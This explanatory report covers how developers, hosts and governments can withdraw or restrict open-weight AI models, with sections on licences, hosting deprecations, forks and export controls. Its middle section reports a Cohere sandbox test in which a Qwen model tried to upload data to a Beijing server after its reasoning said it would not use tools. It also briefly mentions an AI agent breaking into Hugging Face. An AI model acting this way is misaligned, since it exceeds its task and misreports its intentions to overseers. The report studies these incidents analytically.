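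Alibaba had made a more general promise in March, after Qwen's technical lead, Justin Lin Junyang, said he was stepping down. China Daily quoted a company statement that Qwen would "continue to adhere to its open-source strategy". In the quoted sentence, Alibaba didn't specify which models it would open, when, or on what terms. It has arguably kept this promise while closing its flagship model, so a start-up would be unwise to plan around a promise this vague.

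### Models too large for most users to run

The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 12 of them. Servers usually hold eight, so a user needs two servers. Models whose names suggest a small size can also be large. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* lists that model's download as about 360 gigabytes.

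If renting one chip costs $3 an hour, the 16 chips in two servers cost about $35,000 a month, whether or not anyone is using them. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, the same money buys about 2.3 billion tokens, ignoring the charge for input. A law firm that needs a small fraction of that will use a hosting provider instead.

The firm then depends on the provider, which can raise its price, stop offering K3 or switch to a more heavily compressed copy that gives worse answers. The firm can move to another provider with the same weights, usually without adapting its product again. But large providers need Moonshot's agreement to sell access to K3, so the firm's choice of providers still depends partly on Moonshot.

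### Why a frozen model loses value

The law firm's copy will work as well in three years as it does today, as long as new chips and software still support it. But it will have no information about laws passed after its training ended. The firm can include the text of a new law with each question, which works well for one statute but less well when hundreds of small changes affect the answer. It can also fine-tune the model on recent material, although fine-tuning tends to be better for teaching a style or format than new facts.

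The copy also falls behind newer models. On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3 solved a third of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro, launched three months later, solved 81 percent. A security team that stayed with K3 could have faced attackers using a much better model.

Faults also last longer in downloaded models. If somebody finds a phrase that makes a hosted model ignore its instructions, the developer can block the phrase for every customer at once. With a downloaded model, each user has to install a corrected version and repeat their tests, and the developer may not make a corrected version if it is already working on the next generation. Users can add their own filters, but they first have to hear about the fault.

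Interest in most open models fades quickly. Hugging Face's March report found that it peaks almost as soon as a model comes out and lasts about six weeks on average. Yet people keep using some old models for years. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 500 million downloads in 2025 of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which Meta had released the year before. According to the AI Wire, no model published in 2026 was among Hugging Face's 25 most downloaded by August, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022.

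Users keep depending on old models partly because some jobs don't need recent knowledge. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which people and programs downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. It is also awkward to replace. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Project Greenhouse* that even testing a new model of this kind usually means recomputing the numbers for the whole collection of documents. A company with 50 million stored passages might keep the old model for that reason alone, so the popularity of old models partly reflects how hard they are to replace, as well as how slowly they age.

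### The "dead end" argument

Lin and colleagues at the University of Waterloo trained a small model for ranking search results from scratch, partly because they think an organisation that builds on open-weight models can reach a "dead end". Such an organisation takes a developer's latest weights, improves them, and starts again when the next version comes out. If the developer stops publishing, changes its licence or concentrates on abilities the organisation doesn't need, the organisation can still fine-tune its last copy, but it can't make some changes.

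Lin and colleagues give three examples. The organisation might want to rebuild the model with a different mixture of data, such as more Finnish and less English. It might want to change the pre-training objective, the task used to train the network at that stage (usually predicting the next token). Or it might want a different architecture, the arrangement of the network's parts, to handle longer documents efficiently. Each change generally means going back to a stage before the published weights existed, which requires data and training recipes the developer may never have released.

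The organisation could get around some of this by training its copy further on a large amount of Finnish text. But networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new material, and the usual remedy is to mix in some of the original data. Without that data, the organisation has to guess at a substitute and then run tests to find out which abilities the model has lost.

The argument applies mainly to organisations that want to develop models. The law firm never planned to change a pre-training objective, and if its developer stopped publishing, it could pay to switch to another model family. It would be unable to switch only if every suitable developer stopped, or if its clients rejected those that remained. Having the data also doesn't help an organisation that can't afford to use it. Lin and colleagues accept that a university group can't realistically compete with a large company across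 general reasoning, coding and drug discovery, and they chose a narrow task that needed only a handful of chips.

### The Qwen model that tried to send a file to Beijing

Users without training records may also be unable to find out why a model did something. In October 2026 Cohere reported on a test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet connection. Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, a task from a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's work. According to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and tried to upload a line of test text to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Just before this, the model wrote in its reasoning that it wouldn't use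 any tools. The sandbox blocked the upload.

This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and when Cohere reran the same prompt from a clean start, the model wrote a correct rule. But a service that handles 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts.

Cohere looked for the trigger by giving the model the start of a command and collecting hundreds of endings. Between 23 and 36 percent of the endings included a network address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials. But ordinary cloud software legitimately uses the same address, so a model that learned from such software could produce it without any hidden purpose. The percentages are also poor evidence of how the model behaves in normal use, because Cohere wrote the start of an unusual command.

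Cohere couldn't determine whether the model's attempt to reach a Beijing server was deliberate or a leftover from training, such as data that Alibaba had failed to clean, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). A leftover seems more likely because Alibaba probably trained the model to use tools on its own cloud, where saving files to Alibaba storage would be routine, and because the model tried to send a test message, not a user's documents. With the training records, an investigator could check whether the storage address appeared in the practice tasks. The weights contain no record of those tasks, and testing the model might not reveal the cause, since a harmless leftover and a deliberate instruction could produce the same behaviour.

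Alibaba wasn't immediately available for comment outside business hours and does not appear to have replied since in the English-language press. It generally tells users little about its training. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists that model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

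Cohere sells models to governments and businesses that want to avoid foreign suppliers, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a rare fault in a competitor's model, but its general warning is still reasonable. Cohere argues in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that many businesses turned to open weights because they thought a model on their own servers couldn't leak their data. With the weights, Cohere could run the model in isolation and test it repeatedly without Alibaba's help, but it couldn't find the cause of the fault. Retraining wouldn't fully resolve the problem either because, as Lin and colleagues note, a retrained model can pass every test and still have a fault that nobody thought to test for.

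### Is it better to depend on an open model or a closed one?

In an open letter in July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies presented open weights as a way to reduce dependence. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, the companies argued that open weights help customers avoid lock-in and keep control over the knowledge and abilities they build. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also lists a desire for control among the reasons open models have succeeded.

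Downloading a model gives users more control over it. A law firm that fine-tunes a closed model through an API loses the tuned version when the developer retires the model, because that version stays on the developer's servers. If the firm fine-tunes a downloaded model instead, it keeps a working copy. It can also choose between hosting providers that offer the same weights, which limits what each can charge.

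But open weights would do little to close the $180,000 gap in the earlier example. Published tools may let a bit more of the work carry over, but the company's staff would still know model A better than the rival's. The larger benefit is that the company doesn't have to switch models at all. When the developer of a closed model retires it, the company has to spend $100,000 or $280,000 before the retirement date. With a downloaded model, it can keep the old version for another year, spend nothing on switching, and see whether something better comes out. That is very useful to a firm whose work changes slowly, but much less so to one that always needs the latest model.

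| | Open model on the user's own computers | Open model from a hosting provider | Closed hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier raises its price | The user's existing copy costs no more to run | The user can move to another provider, if there is one | The user pays or adapts another model |
| The supplier drops the model | The copy still works | The user finds another provider or buys hardware | The user has to adapt another model |
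| Someone finds a fault | The user installs a new version, if the developer publishes one | The provider can install it | The developer can correct it for everyone |
| The model refuses a legitimate request | The user can try to train the refusal away | The user can do the same on a provider that accepts modified weights | The developer decides |
| The user's data | Stays on the user's computers, if they are secure | Goes to the provider | Goes to the developer or its cloud partner |

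A closed model's refusals can be a serious problem in an emergency. The AI Wire describes an AI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. When the company's staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* describes what appears to be the same attack and adds that users of a closed model had launched it unintentionally.

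The supplier of a closed model can also change what its customers get. Lin and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Fable 5. At launch, it passed requests flagged by its safeguards, including some about biology and cybersecurity, to a less capable model. Customers couldn't use Fable 5 at all for part of June 2026. But they didn't need to buy chips, hire specialists or install corrections, and a small firm may reasonably prefer an occasional interruption to doing all that itself.

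The size of an open model strongly affects how independent its users are. A law firm that fine-tunes the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 can run it on a single server for as long as it likes. A firm that relies on the larger K3 has the right to keep a copy but probably can't afford to run it. If its hosting provider dropped K3 and no other provider offered it, the firm would be in much the same position as a customer whose closed model had been retired.

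## What can a developer take back after a release?

A developer can't delete a model from other people's computers, but it can take away almost everything else it provides. For example, it can close the download page or stop publishing new versions. Any such step after release is a withdrawal. Withdrawals range from those that delay users by a few minutes to those that can undermine a business.

| What the developer withdraws | Can it do so? | Who is hurt | How fast |
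|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people have downloaded | No, unless it can persuade or legally compel each holder to delete them | Hardly anyone | Not applicable |
| The official download page | Yes, at any moment | People and programs that fetch the model when they need it | At once, but another copy usually solves the problem |
| Hosted access | Yes on its own service; other hosting providers decide for theirs | Users who can't run the model themselves | On the closing date, often after a few weeks' notice |
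| The legal right to use the model | It depends on the licence | Mostly companies with assets and a reputation to lose | Immediately on paper, but a dispute could last years |
| Support and fixes | Yes, unless it has promised them in a contract | Users who run into a new fault | Not until somebody finds a fault |
| The name | Usually | People who publish or sell derivative models | When they have to relabel their products |
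| Future versions | Yes, without notice or a reason | Users who were counting on improvements | Over months, as their copies fall behind |

### Removed downloads

In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that it hadn't actively maintained. But that same week LAION, the group behind the model's training data, released a version of the data with links to child abuse images removed. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes the model as particularly implicated in producing such images, so Runway's explanation may be incomplete.

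The removal immediately broke programs that fetched the weights from Runway's address. A user who wanted to fine-tune the model reported the missing page in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, and another user replied with the address of an identical copy. An account with a single member hosts that copy, and Hugging Face's *SD v1.5 community* page has shown 2.36 million recent downloads of it. Users therefore lost very little. The removal also achieved very little for David Thiel, the Stanford researcher who had found the abuse images and wanted the "tainted models" out of circulation.

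Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers published in April 2024 and deleted within hours. Android Authority reported that the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded and re-uploaded the model, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could remove it from the internet.

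Microsoft has removed several other models since then. It published VibeVoice-TTS, which turns text into long spoken conversations, on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later it removed the code because people had used the model in ways it hadn't intended, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page. The page still links to a set of the weights, but these are of little use without code to run them. Volunteers had kept copies of the code, and in one of them, *ViPodspeak*, they have added unofficial tools for fine-tuning, which Microsoft's own code didn't offer.

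In 2026 Microsoft also removed the Hugging Face pages of two image generators, Lens-Turbo and Mage-Flow. The Decoder's *Microsoft Research's Lens proves detailed captions matter more than raw scale* reported that Microsoft had released Lens under the MIT licence. SceneWorks, a software maker, assembled its copy, *Lens-Turbo*, from other public copies for its own use, after checking that every weight was identical. Mage-Flow came out on 22 July, according to KOCPC's *Microsoft open source Mage-Flow image model* (2026). A volunteer who had saved it now offers it as *Mage-Flow*, also under the original MIT licence. The volunteer says the weights are unaltered, but users can't confirm this without something from Microsoft to compare them with.

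These models survived because many people wanted them. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) traced which models on Hugging Face descend from which others. Of the 33,870 source models it identified, 1,612 (nearly 5 percent) had been deleted. Most were probably much less famous than Stable Diffusion, and some may have no surviving copy.

The platform that hosts a model can also remove it. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. Users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. In November 2026 Hugging Face removed a model that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks. But in July it had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards,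 and many are still there, as Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, so a company that publishes its own models will soon be able to decide which other models stay on the main download site.

### Hosted access

Most users of a very large open-weight model depend on a hosting provider, which can drop the model without the developer's agreement. On 8 May 2026 the internet company Cloudflare confirmed that it would drop 18 models 22 days later. Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) lists versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

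Cloudflare planned to redirect requests for K2.5 automatically to K2.6, which costs more. A customer who missed the announcement would have received a larger bill and answers from a model it had never tested, with no error message. At Databricks, another hosting provider, requests to a retired model fail and customers can't restart the service they built on it, according to the company's *Retired models policy*. This causes more disruption at first, but a bank that uses a model to check payments might prefer an obvious failure to a change in its results that it might not notice.

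| Service | What ends | Usual or actual notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed models in general use | Six months |
| Databricks | Hosted models | Three months |
| Anthropic | Closed models | 60 days |
| GitHub Models | The whole service, on 30 July 2026 | 29 days |
| Cloudflare | 18 models, on 30 May 2026 | 22 days |

*When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how open-source applications cope when a hosted model disappears, is the source of the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. The study also found that preview models can disappear after only two weeks. GitHub (2026) closed its service even to active customers. So a customer using an open-weight model through a hosting provider may get less warning than one using a closed model.

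Cloudflare's customers could take the weights of a retired model to another provider, which users of a retired OpenAI model can't do. Databricks' *Generative AI models maintenance policy* lets customers keep a retired model running if they move it to computing capacity reserved for them. Customers who switch to a different model have to replace any adapters they trained. Cloudflare therefore kept the versions of its models that accept adapters, and promised to give users time to train new adapters before it drops those versions.

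### Can a developer revoke the licence?

If a developer ends a user's legal right to use a model, the user's copy still works, but running it may be illegal. Whether the developer can end that right depends mainly on the licence it chose at release.

Apache 2.0 gives the clearest protection. Its copyright license is "perpetual" and "irrevocable" (SPDX, *Apache License 2.0*), so Google can't end a company's right to use Gemma 4, which uses this license, just to sell a newer model. A company that sues over patents in the model loses only the patent license. It can keep its copy, but a contributor could then sue it for patent infringement.

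The MIT licence doesn't mention revocation, so whether a developer can revoke it depends on general law. Someone who grants a bare permission can usually withdraw it at any time, as a host can ask a guest to leave. But according to Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, open licences nearly always form part of a contract, and a person can't leave a contract just because they changed their mind. In *Switching Open Software Terms* (2022), he calls it "dubious and difficult at best" to take back an MIT licence from someone who hasn't broken it. Courts may also apply estoppel, which protects people who reasonably relied on a promise. A hospital that had spent heavily on adapting an MIT-licensed model would have a good argument for estoppel.

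No court has fully tested these arguments. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and it isn't obvious what a developer gets from a stranger who downloads a free file. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over model railway software, an American appeals court accepted that publishers of free software do receive something of value. The publisher in that case wanted this outcome, but a legal guide from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, points out that a publisher trying to escape its own licence would argue the opposite. The guide's author knew of no other decision that had examined the question in depth.

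In 2025 a programmer asked the Open Source Initiative to approve an "Irrevocable MIT License", which would have barred copyright holders from revoking or relicensing versions they had already released. Berkus (2025), in *License Review Submission*, doubted that a licence could force this on a copyright holder. Part of the difficulty may be that the proposal went further than Apache 2.0, which stops publishers from withdrawing permission but lets them also offer the same work on other terms.

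A developer would also struggle to revoke an MIT licence in practice, because old copies keep circulating with the original licence text attached. Mitchell (2023), in *Two Kinds of “Relicensing”*, wonders whether this protection is weakening as people increasingly get software from a few central sites. He also thinks a large company might one day send a revocation notice just to delay a competitor. The notice could work even if it had no legal force, since a small hosting provider might drop a model rather than pay for a lawsuit.

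Licences that developers write themselves often give them much more power:

| Licence | What can end the user's rights | What the user must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | A patent lawsuit over the model ends the patent rights only | Nothing, but it may face patent claims |
| MIT | The text doesn't mention revocation; the developer probably can't end them at will | Nothing, unless a court accepts the revocation |
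| Llama 4 | A breach, if Meta chooses to act; a lawsuit claiming that Llama infringes the user's rights, automatically | "Delete and cease use of the Llama Materials" |
| Gemma before version 4 | A breach, if Google chooses to act | Delete "all copies of Gemma and Model Derivatives" and stop using and sharing them |

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* allows the company to restrict uses that it "reasonably believes" break the terms, without first ending the licence. Neither this document nor Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires the company to give users notice or time to correct a mistake.

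If an insurer used one of these models to sort claims and lost its licence to use the model, it would have to shut down the sorting service and delete the original weights, any compressed versions and its backups. Under Meta's terms, the insurer owns the changes it made to Llama, so it could argue for keeping an adapter. But the adapter would be useless without the Llama weights it was trained for.

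Google's terms for Gemma go further, because the insurer would also have to delete any separate model it had trained on Gemma's outputs to behave like Gemma. It could keep the outputs, such as summaries of old claims, because the terms exclude them from the definition of a derivative. It would also keep the examples and test questions its staff wrote.

Neither Meta nor Google reserves a right to end the agreement merely because its strategy has changed, so a company that follows the terms and doesn't sue the developer is fairly safe under all four licences. A developer therefore has no easy legal way to withdraw a model from users who comply. Withdrawal is even harder if copyright doesn't cover weights, since users may then not need the developer's permission at all.

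### Support, fixes and names

Under Apache 2.0, the Llama 4 licence and the older Gemma terms, developers supply the model "as is", so they can stop correcting faults without breaking a promise. Google says in its terms only that it "may" update Gemma. Runway's account of Stable Diffusion 1.5 implies that the company had stopped maintaining the model before it closed the page. Users wouldn't have noticed until something went wrong.

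Companies also rarely let other people use their names freely. Apache 2.0 allows people to state where a model came from, but gives no general right to the developer's trademarks, so somebody could say they had improved Gemma 4 but couldn't sell the result as Gemma 5. Meta allows use of the "Llama" trademark only to comply with its own naming rule. If Meta ended the licence, the publisher of a derivative model would lose both the model and the right to use the name. Losing the name would do more harm to a publisher whose customers search for "Llama" than to a law firm that can easily rename an internal tool.

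### When software companies changed their licences

Software companies have often moved from open-source licences to stricter ones, and their users' responses show what people can do when a supplier closes future versions. Mitchell points out that these companies changed the terms only for new work. Anyone could keep using and changing the last open version, or start a separate project from it, which developers call a fork.

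| Program | When the company announced stricter terms | Previous licence | How users continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | October 2018 | AGPL | No fork became a major successor; others built compatible databases |
| Elasticsearch, a search engine | January 2021 | Apache 2.0 | OpenSearch, which Amazon started |
| Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers | August 2023 | Mozilla Public License | OpenTofu |
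| Redis, a database that keeps data in memory | March 2024 | BSD, similar to MIT | Valkey |

MongoDB, Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp mainly wanted to stop cloud providers from selling the companies' programs as a service without paying them. Moonshot's clause for large hosting providers has the same aim. MongoDB wrote a licence under which a company selling the database as a service must publish the software behind the whole service. Elastic and Redis later offered the same licence as one of two options. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, chose terms that bar competing products.

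Redis announced its new terms on 20 March 2024. Eight days later the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts software projects, announced Valkey with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Programmers who had helped maintain Redis moved to Valkey and built it from Redis 7.2.4, the last version under the old licence. Most programs written for that version could use Valkey with little or no change. Elastic added an open-source licence again in 2024 and Redis did the same in 2025, possibly because the forks had shown how easily users could leave.

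Relicensing can also loosen the terms on a program or model. Google adopted Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 but left earlier Gemma models under the old terms, so a company that still uses an older model has to keep to terms that Google can enforce by ending the licence. Google could have offered the earlier models under Apache 2.0 too, which Mitchell calls retroactive relicensing, and users could then have chosen whichever terms they preferred.

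### Why a model is harder to continue

Valkey's programmers started with the same source code that Redis's engineers had used, but someone who wants to continue developing a model usually has only the finished weights. Lin and colleagues describe training as a graph in which each point is an artifact and each arrow is a computation that turns some artifacts into another. One arrow leads from raw text to the base weights, and the next leads from these weights and a set of examples to the finished model. A person who has only the finished weights can add new arrows, by fine-tuning for example. But if the earlier points and arrows are private, that person can't change the earlier steps and rerun them, which is the "dead end" that Lin and colleagues warn about.

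Developers usually keep their data and recipes private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Projects such as OLMo do publish everything, but few people depend on them as heavily as on Qwen or Llama.

Relicensing also takes more away from users of a model than from users of software. After Redis changed its terms, the programmers who continued the earlier version as Valkey lacked only the code Redis added later, and they could write similar features themselves. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on stricter terms than K2, and because K3 is a different set of weights, nobody could start with K2 and write the missing part.

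Small improvements to a model are also difficult to combine, so a large group of volunteers can improve a program much more easily than a model. If one programmer makes Valkey faster and another fixes a security fault, the project can usually include both changes. If one group fine-tunes a model for Finnish and another fine-tunes it for medical questions, both have altered many of the same weights. People do merge such models, for instance by averaging their weights, but they have to test the result to find out which abilities remain.

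Even with the data and recipe, training a successor model takes a great deal of computing. Twenty engineers at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year and might be enough to maintain a software fork. The same money would cover 2 percent of a $250 million training run, and the next generation would need another run. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025 when discussing open-weight models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," according to RedMonk. Amazon did help fund Valkey, a software fork that costs far less and protects a service Amazon already sells.

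Cloud companies may also lack the right to sell a successor on their own terms. In the text Willison quotes, K3's rule for large hosting providers covers derivative works as well as the original. If Amazon and Google improved K3 together, they would still need Moonshot's agreement to sell access to the result. Redis's old licence did not give the company that power over Valkey.

Companies with enough money can still develop a published model much further, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Users of language models also need an exact successor less than Redis's users did. A program that stores its data in Redis needs a replacement that obeys the same commands, whereas most language models can accept the same question in ordinary English, although their answers will differ. A user whose model family ends may therefore do better to accept the work of switching to another than to join a fork.

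### The withdrawal that matters most

For most users, the most serious loss comes when a developer stops releasing new versions, which it can do without breaking a law or a contract. Removing a model that is already released is less serious because copies usually survive outside the company.

A developer can take back the prospect of better open models without formally withdrawing anything, as Meta did with Llama. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the Muse models, and the Llama licences remain in force. But *Life After Llama* reports that many developers who had built projects on Llama were worried when Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. They could no longer expect a better Llama, which no licence had promised them. Alibaba's users were in a similar position when it kept Qwen4-Max closed.

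The loss from being left with an older model grows quickly while AI is improving this fast. Using data from METR, which measures AI by how long its tasks would take a skilled person, Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks open models can complete with about a 50% success rate doubles every 3.9 months. If that continued for a year, new open models could handle tasks more than eight times as long as a model frozen today can. Users whose work rarely needs a newer model would lose much less.

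Losing hosted access is the most urgent threat to a firm that can't run its model itself, because it may have only three weeks to move. Other providers can solve that problem if they offer the same weights. When a developer stops publishing weights, other developers' models can reduce the harm, but only if they suit the user. A company that refuses to use Chinese models has far fewer alternatives, so one American developer's decision to stop could leave it with an ageing copy or a closed service.

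## How can governments cut off or reshape open releases?

Governments can stop a developer from publishing its next model, forbid companies to host or buy a model, or give legal advantages to particular kinds of release. Like developers, they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. China has proposed licensing new releases by its own companies, the United States has mostly debated how to restrict Chinese models, and the European Union exempts some open models from paperwork.

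### China's proposed export controls

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The restricted list is much longer than the banned list, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the catalogue. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The notice from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) groups the 23 under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment.

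According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China's list of prohibited exports includes models trained on the state's most sensitive data, agents that serve defence or core government work, and AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Companies could not export these under any licence. AI that helps people find software flaws is only restricted, so companies could apply for permission to export it.

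A ministry spokesperson said that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, as reported in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The answer varies with how a foreign customer gets the model:

| How the customer gets a restricted model | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
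| As a lightweight version on the customer's own device | Outside the controls |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| By downloading weights that the developer publishes later | Covered, but with an automatic licence |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Covered, but an automatic licence may be available |
| As a private copy on the customer's servers abroad | Covered; the developer has to apply for a licence |

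The proposal would make private copies harder to supply than either hosted access or public weights. Suppose a European bank wants to run Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max on its own servers, and the model meets the test for restriction. Alibaba would have to apply for a licence to install it there. Without a licence, the bank could still use the model through Alibaba's API or download the public weights of the older Qwen3.8-Max.

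Hosted access might not stay exempt. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

### Which models would count as restricted?

Three thresholds for large models circulated on social media after the announcement: more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, and an ability that ranks in the world's top ten. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, lists all three. The main text of the ministry's notice includes none of these numbers and leaves the technical scope to an annex. But Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports the 2 trillion figure. Rong's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article for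 a Chinese news magazine, gives all three thresholds and adds that a model needs to meet only one. The figures are therefore probably right for the draft, though the ministries could still change them.

Rong applied the thresholds to existing models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The new rules would exempt the downloadable versions of K3, Qwen3.8-Max and V4 Pro because their weights are already public, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

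The ranking threshold could be awkward to apply. A model that is restricted at release could drop out of the top ten a few months later without having changed. Whether a model is restricted also depends on which ranking the ministries use. K3, for example, came third on one well-known index and tenth on another.

The American AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. It controlled exports of the weights of closed models above that threshold but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply. China's proposal is stricter towards open models because developers would need a licence before publishing, even if it were granted automatically.

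### Registration, and the next release

Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they sell the technology to a foreign buyer, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The ministry can require registration in other cases too. Exporters must report the recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price. The ministry wants to gauge demand for these exports and guard against risks, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

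Rong links the new policy to Manus, which developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy the company that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would stay independent. The requirement to register a change of control would give officials earlier notice of similar sales.

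On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Some English reports described this as permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quoted a translation in which the companies "obtained" open-source and licensing rights. The Chinese post doesn't mention officials granting any rights, and the notice calls for registration, not approval. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters. If the post is accurate, the two companies treated new open releases as exports they had to register, and finished the process within a week.

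Under the final rules, a developer would need a licence for each new open release of a restricted model. The ministry says it will issue these almost as soon as a company reports the release, but it could later stop issuing them automatically. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, concluded that Beijing is making clear it can cut off open models but isn't doing so. If it did, someone who had downloaded K3 could keep using it but might never get K4.

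Two months before the proposal, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could already stop companies from publishing weights, through legal or other means. He inferred that officials had considered the risks of K3 and earlier models acceptable. Xi Jinping endorsed openness in a July 2026 speech but also called for security and control, and Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

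Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would lead to a ban, because the state already monitors the platforms they would have to organise on. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger, which fits the proposal's attention to malicious code. Open releases have continued so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and the ministries had apparently not issued the final catalogue by early December.

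### American options against Chinese models

American officials have several ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models, but most work better against companies than against files.

The Commerce Department can block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries under its information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules, but it has rarely done so. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and Kaspersky had to stop sending updates that September. Existing users could legally keep using the software, but without updates it became less useful against new viruses. A similar order against Moonshot might let American companies keep running old copies of K3 but cut them off from Moonshot's support.

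Two US blacklists have quite different effects. The Treasury's sanctions list bars Americans from nearly all dealings with a listed company. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans can send to a company, but doesn't generally stop them from buying its products or downloading its files. Z.ai, then usually known as Zhipu, was added to the Entity List in January 2025 and has kept publishing models that Americans use. Putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist, as was threatened in August, would therefore have very different consequences depending on the list.

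Procurement bans are the easiest to impose, because a government can decide what its own staff use. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, and the defence policy law passed that December requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would extend such restrictions to federal agencies generally and to AI from other Chinese developers.

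| Tool | Effect on a free download | Effect on a paid hosting agreement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICTS rules | Uncertain, because the law protects "information" | The Commerce Department could block it | No order against a Chinese open-weight model known |
| Treasury sanctions | Uncertain, for the same reason | Illegal without a special licence | No sanctions on a major Chinese model developer known |
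| Entity List | None in most cases | Limits what the American company can send, but not what it can pay | Z.ai is listed; no listing of Moonshot known |
| Procurement bans | Agencies covered by the ban can't use the model | Suppliers may have to keep it out of government work | Several bans on DeepSeek in force; the wider federal bill doesn't appear to have passed |

A procurement ban is harder to apply to derivative models. A ban on only Chinese products would miss Composer 2, which the American company Cursor built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. If the ban also covered every derivative, agencies would have to find out where each supplier's weights came from.

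### Is a free download "information" or a transaction?

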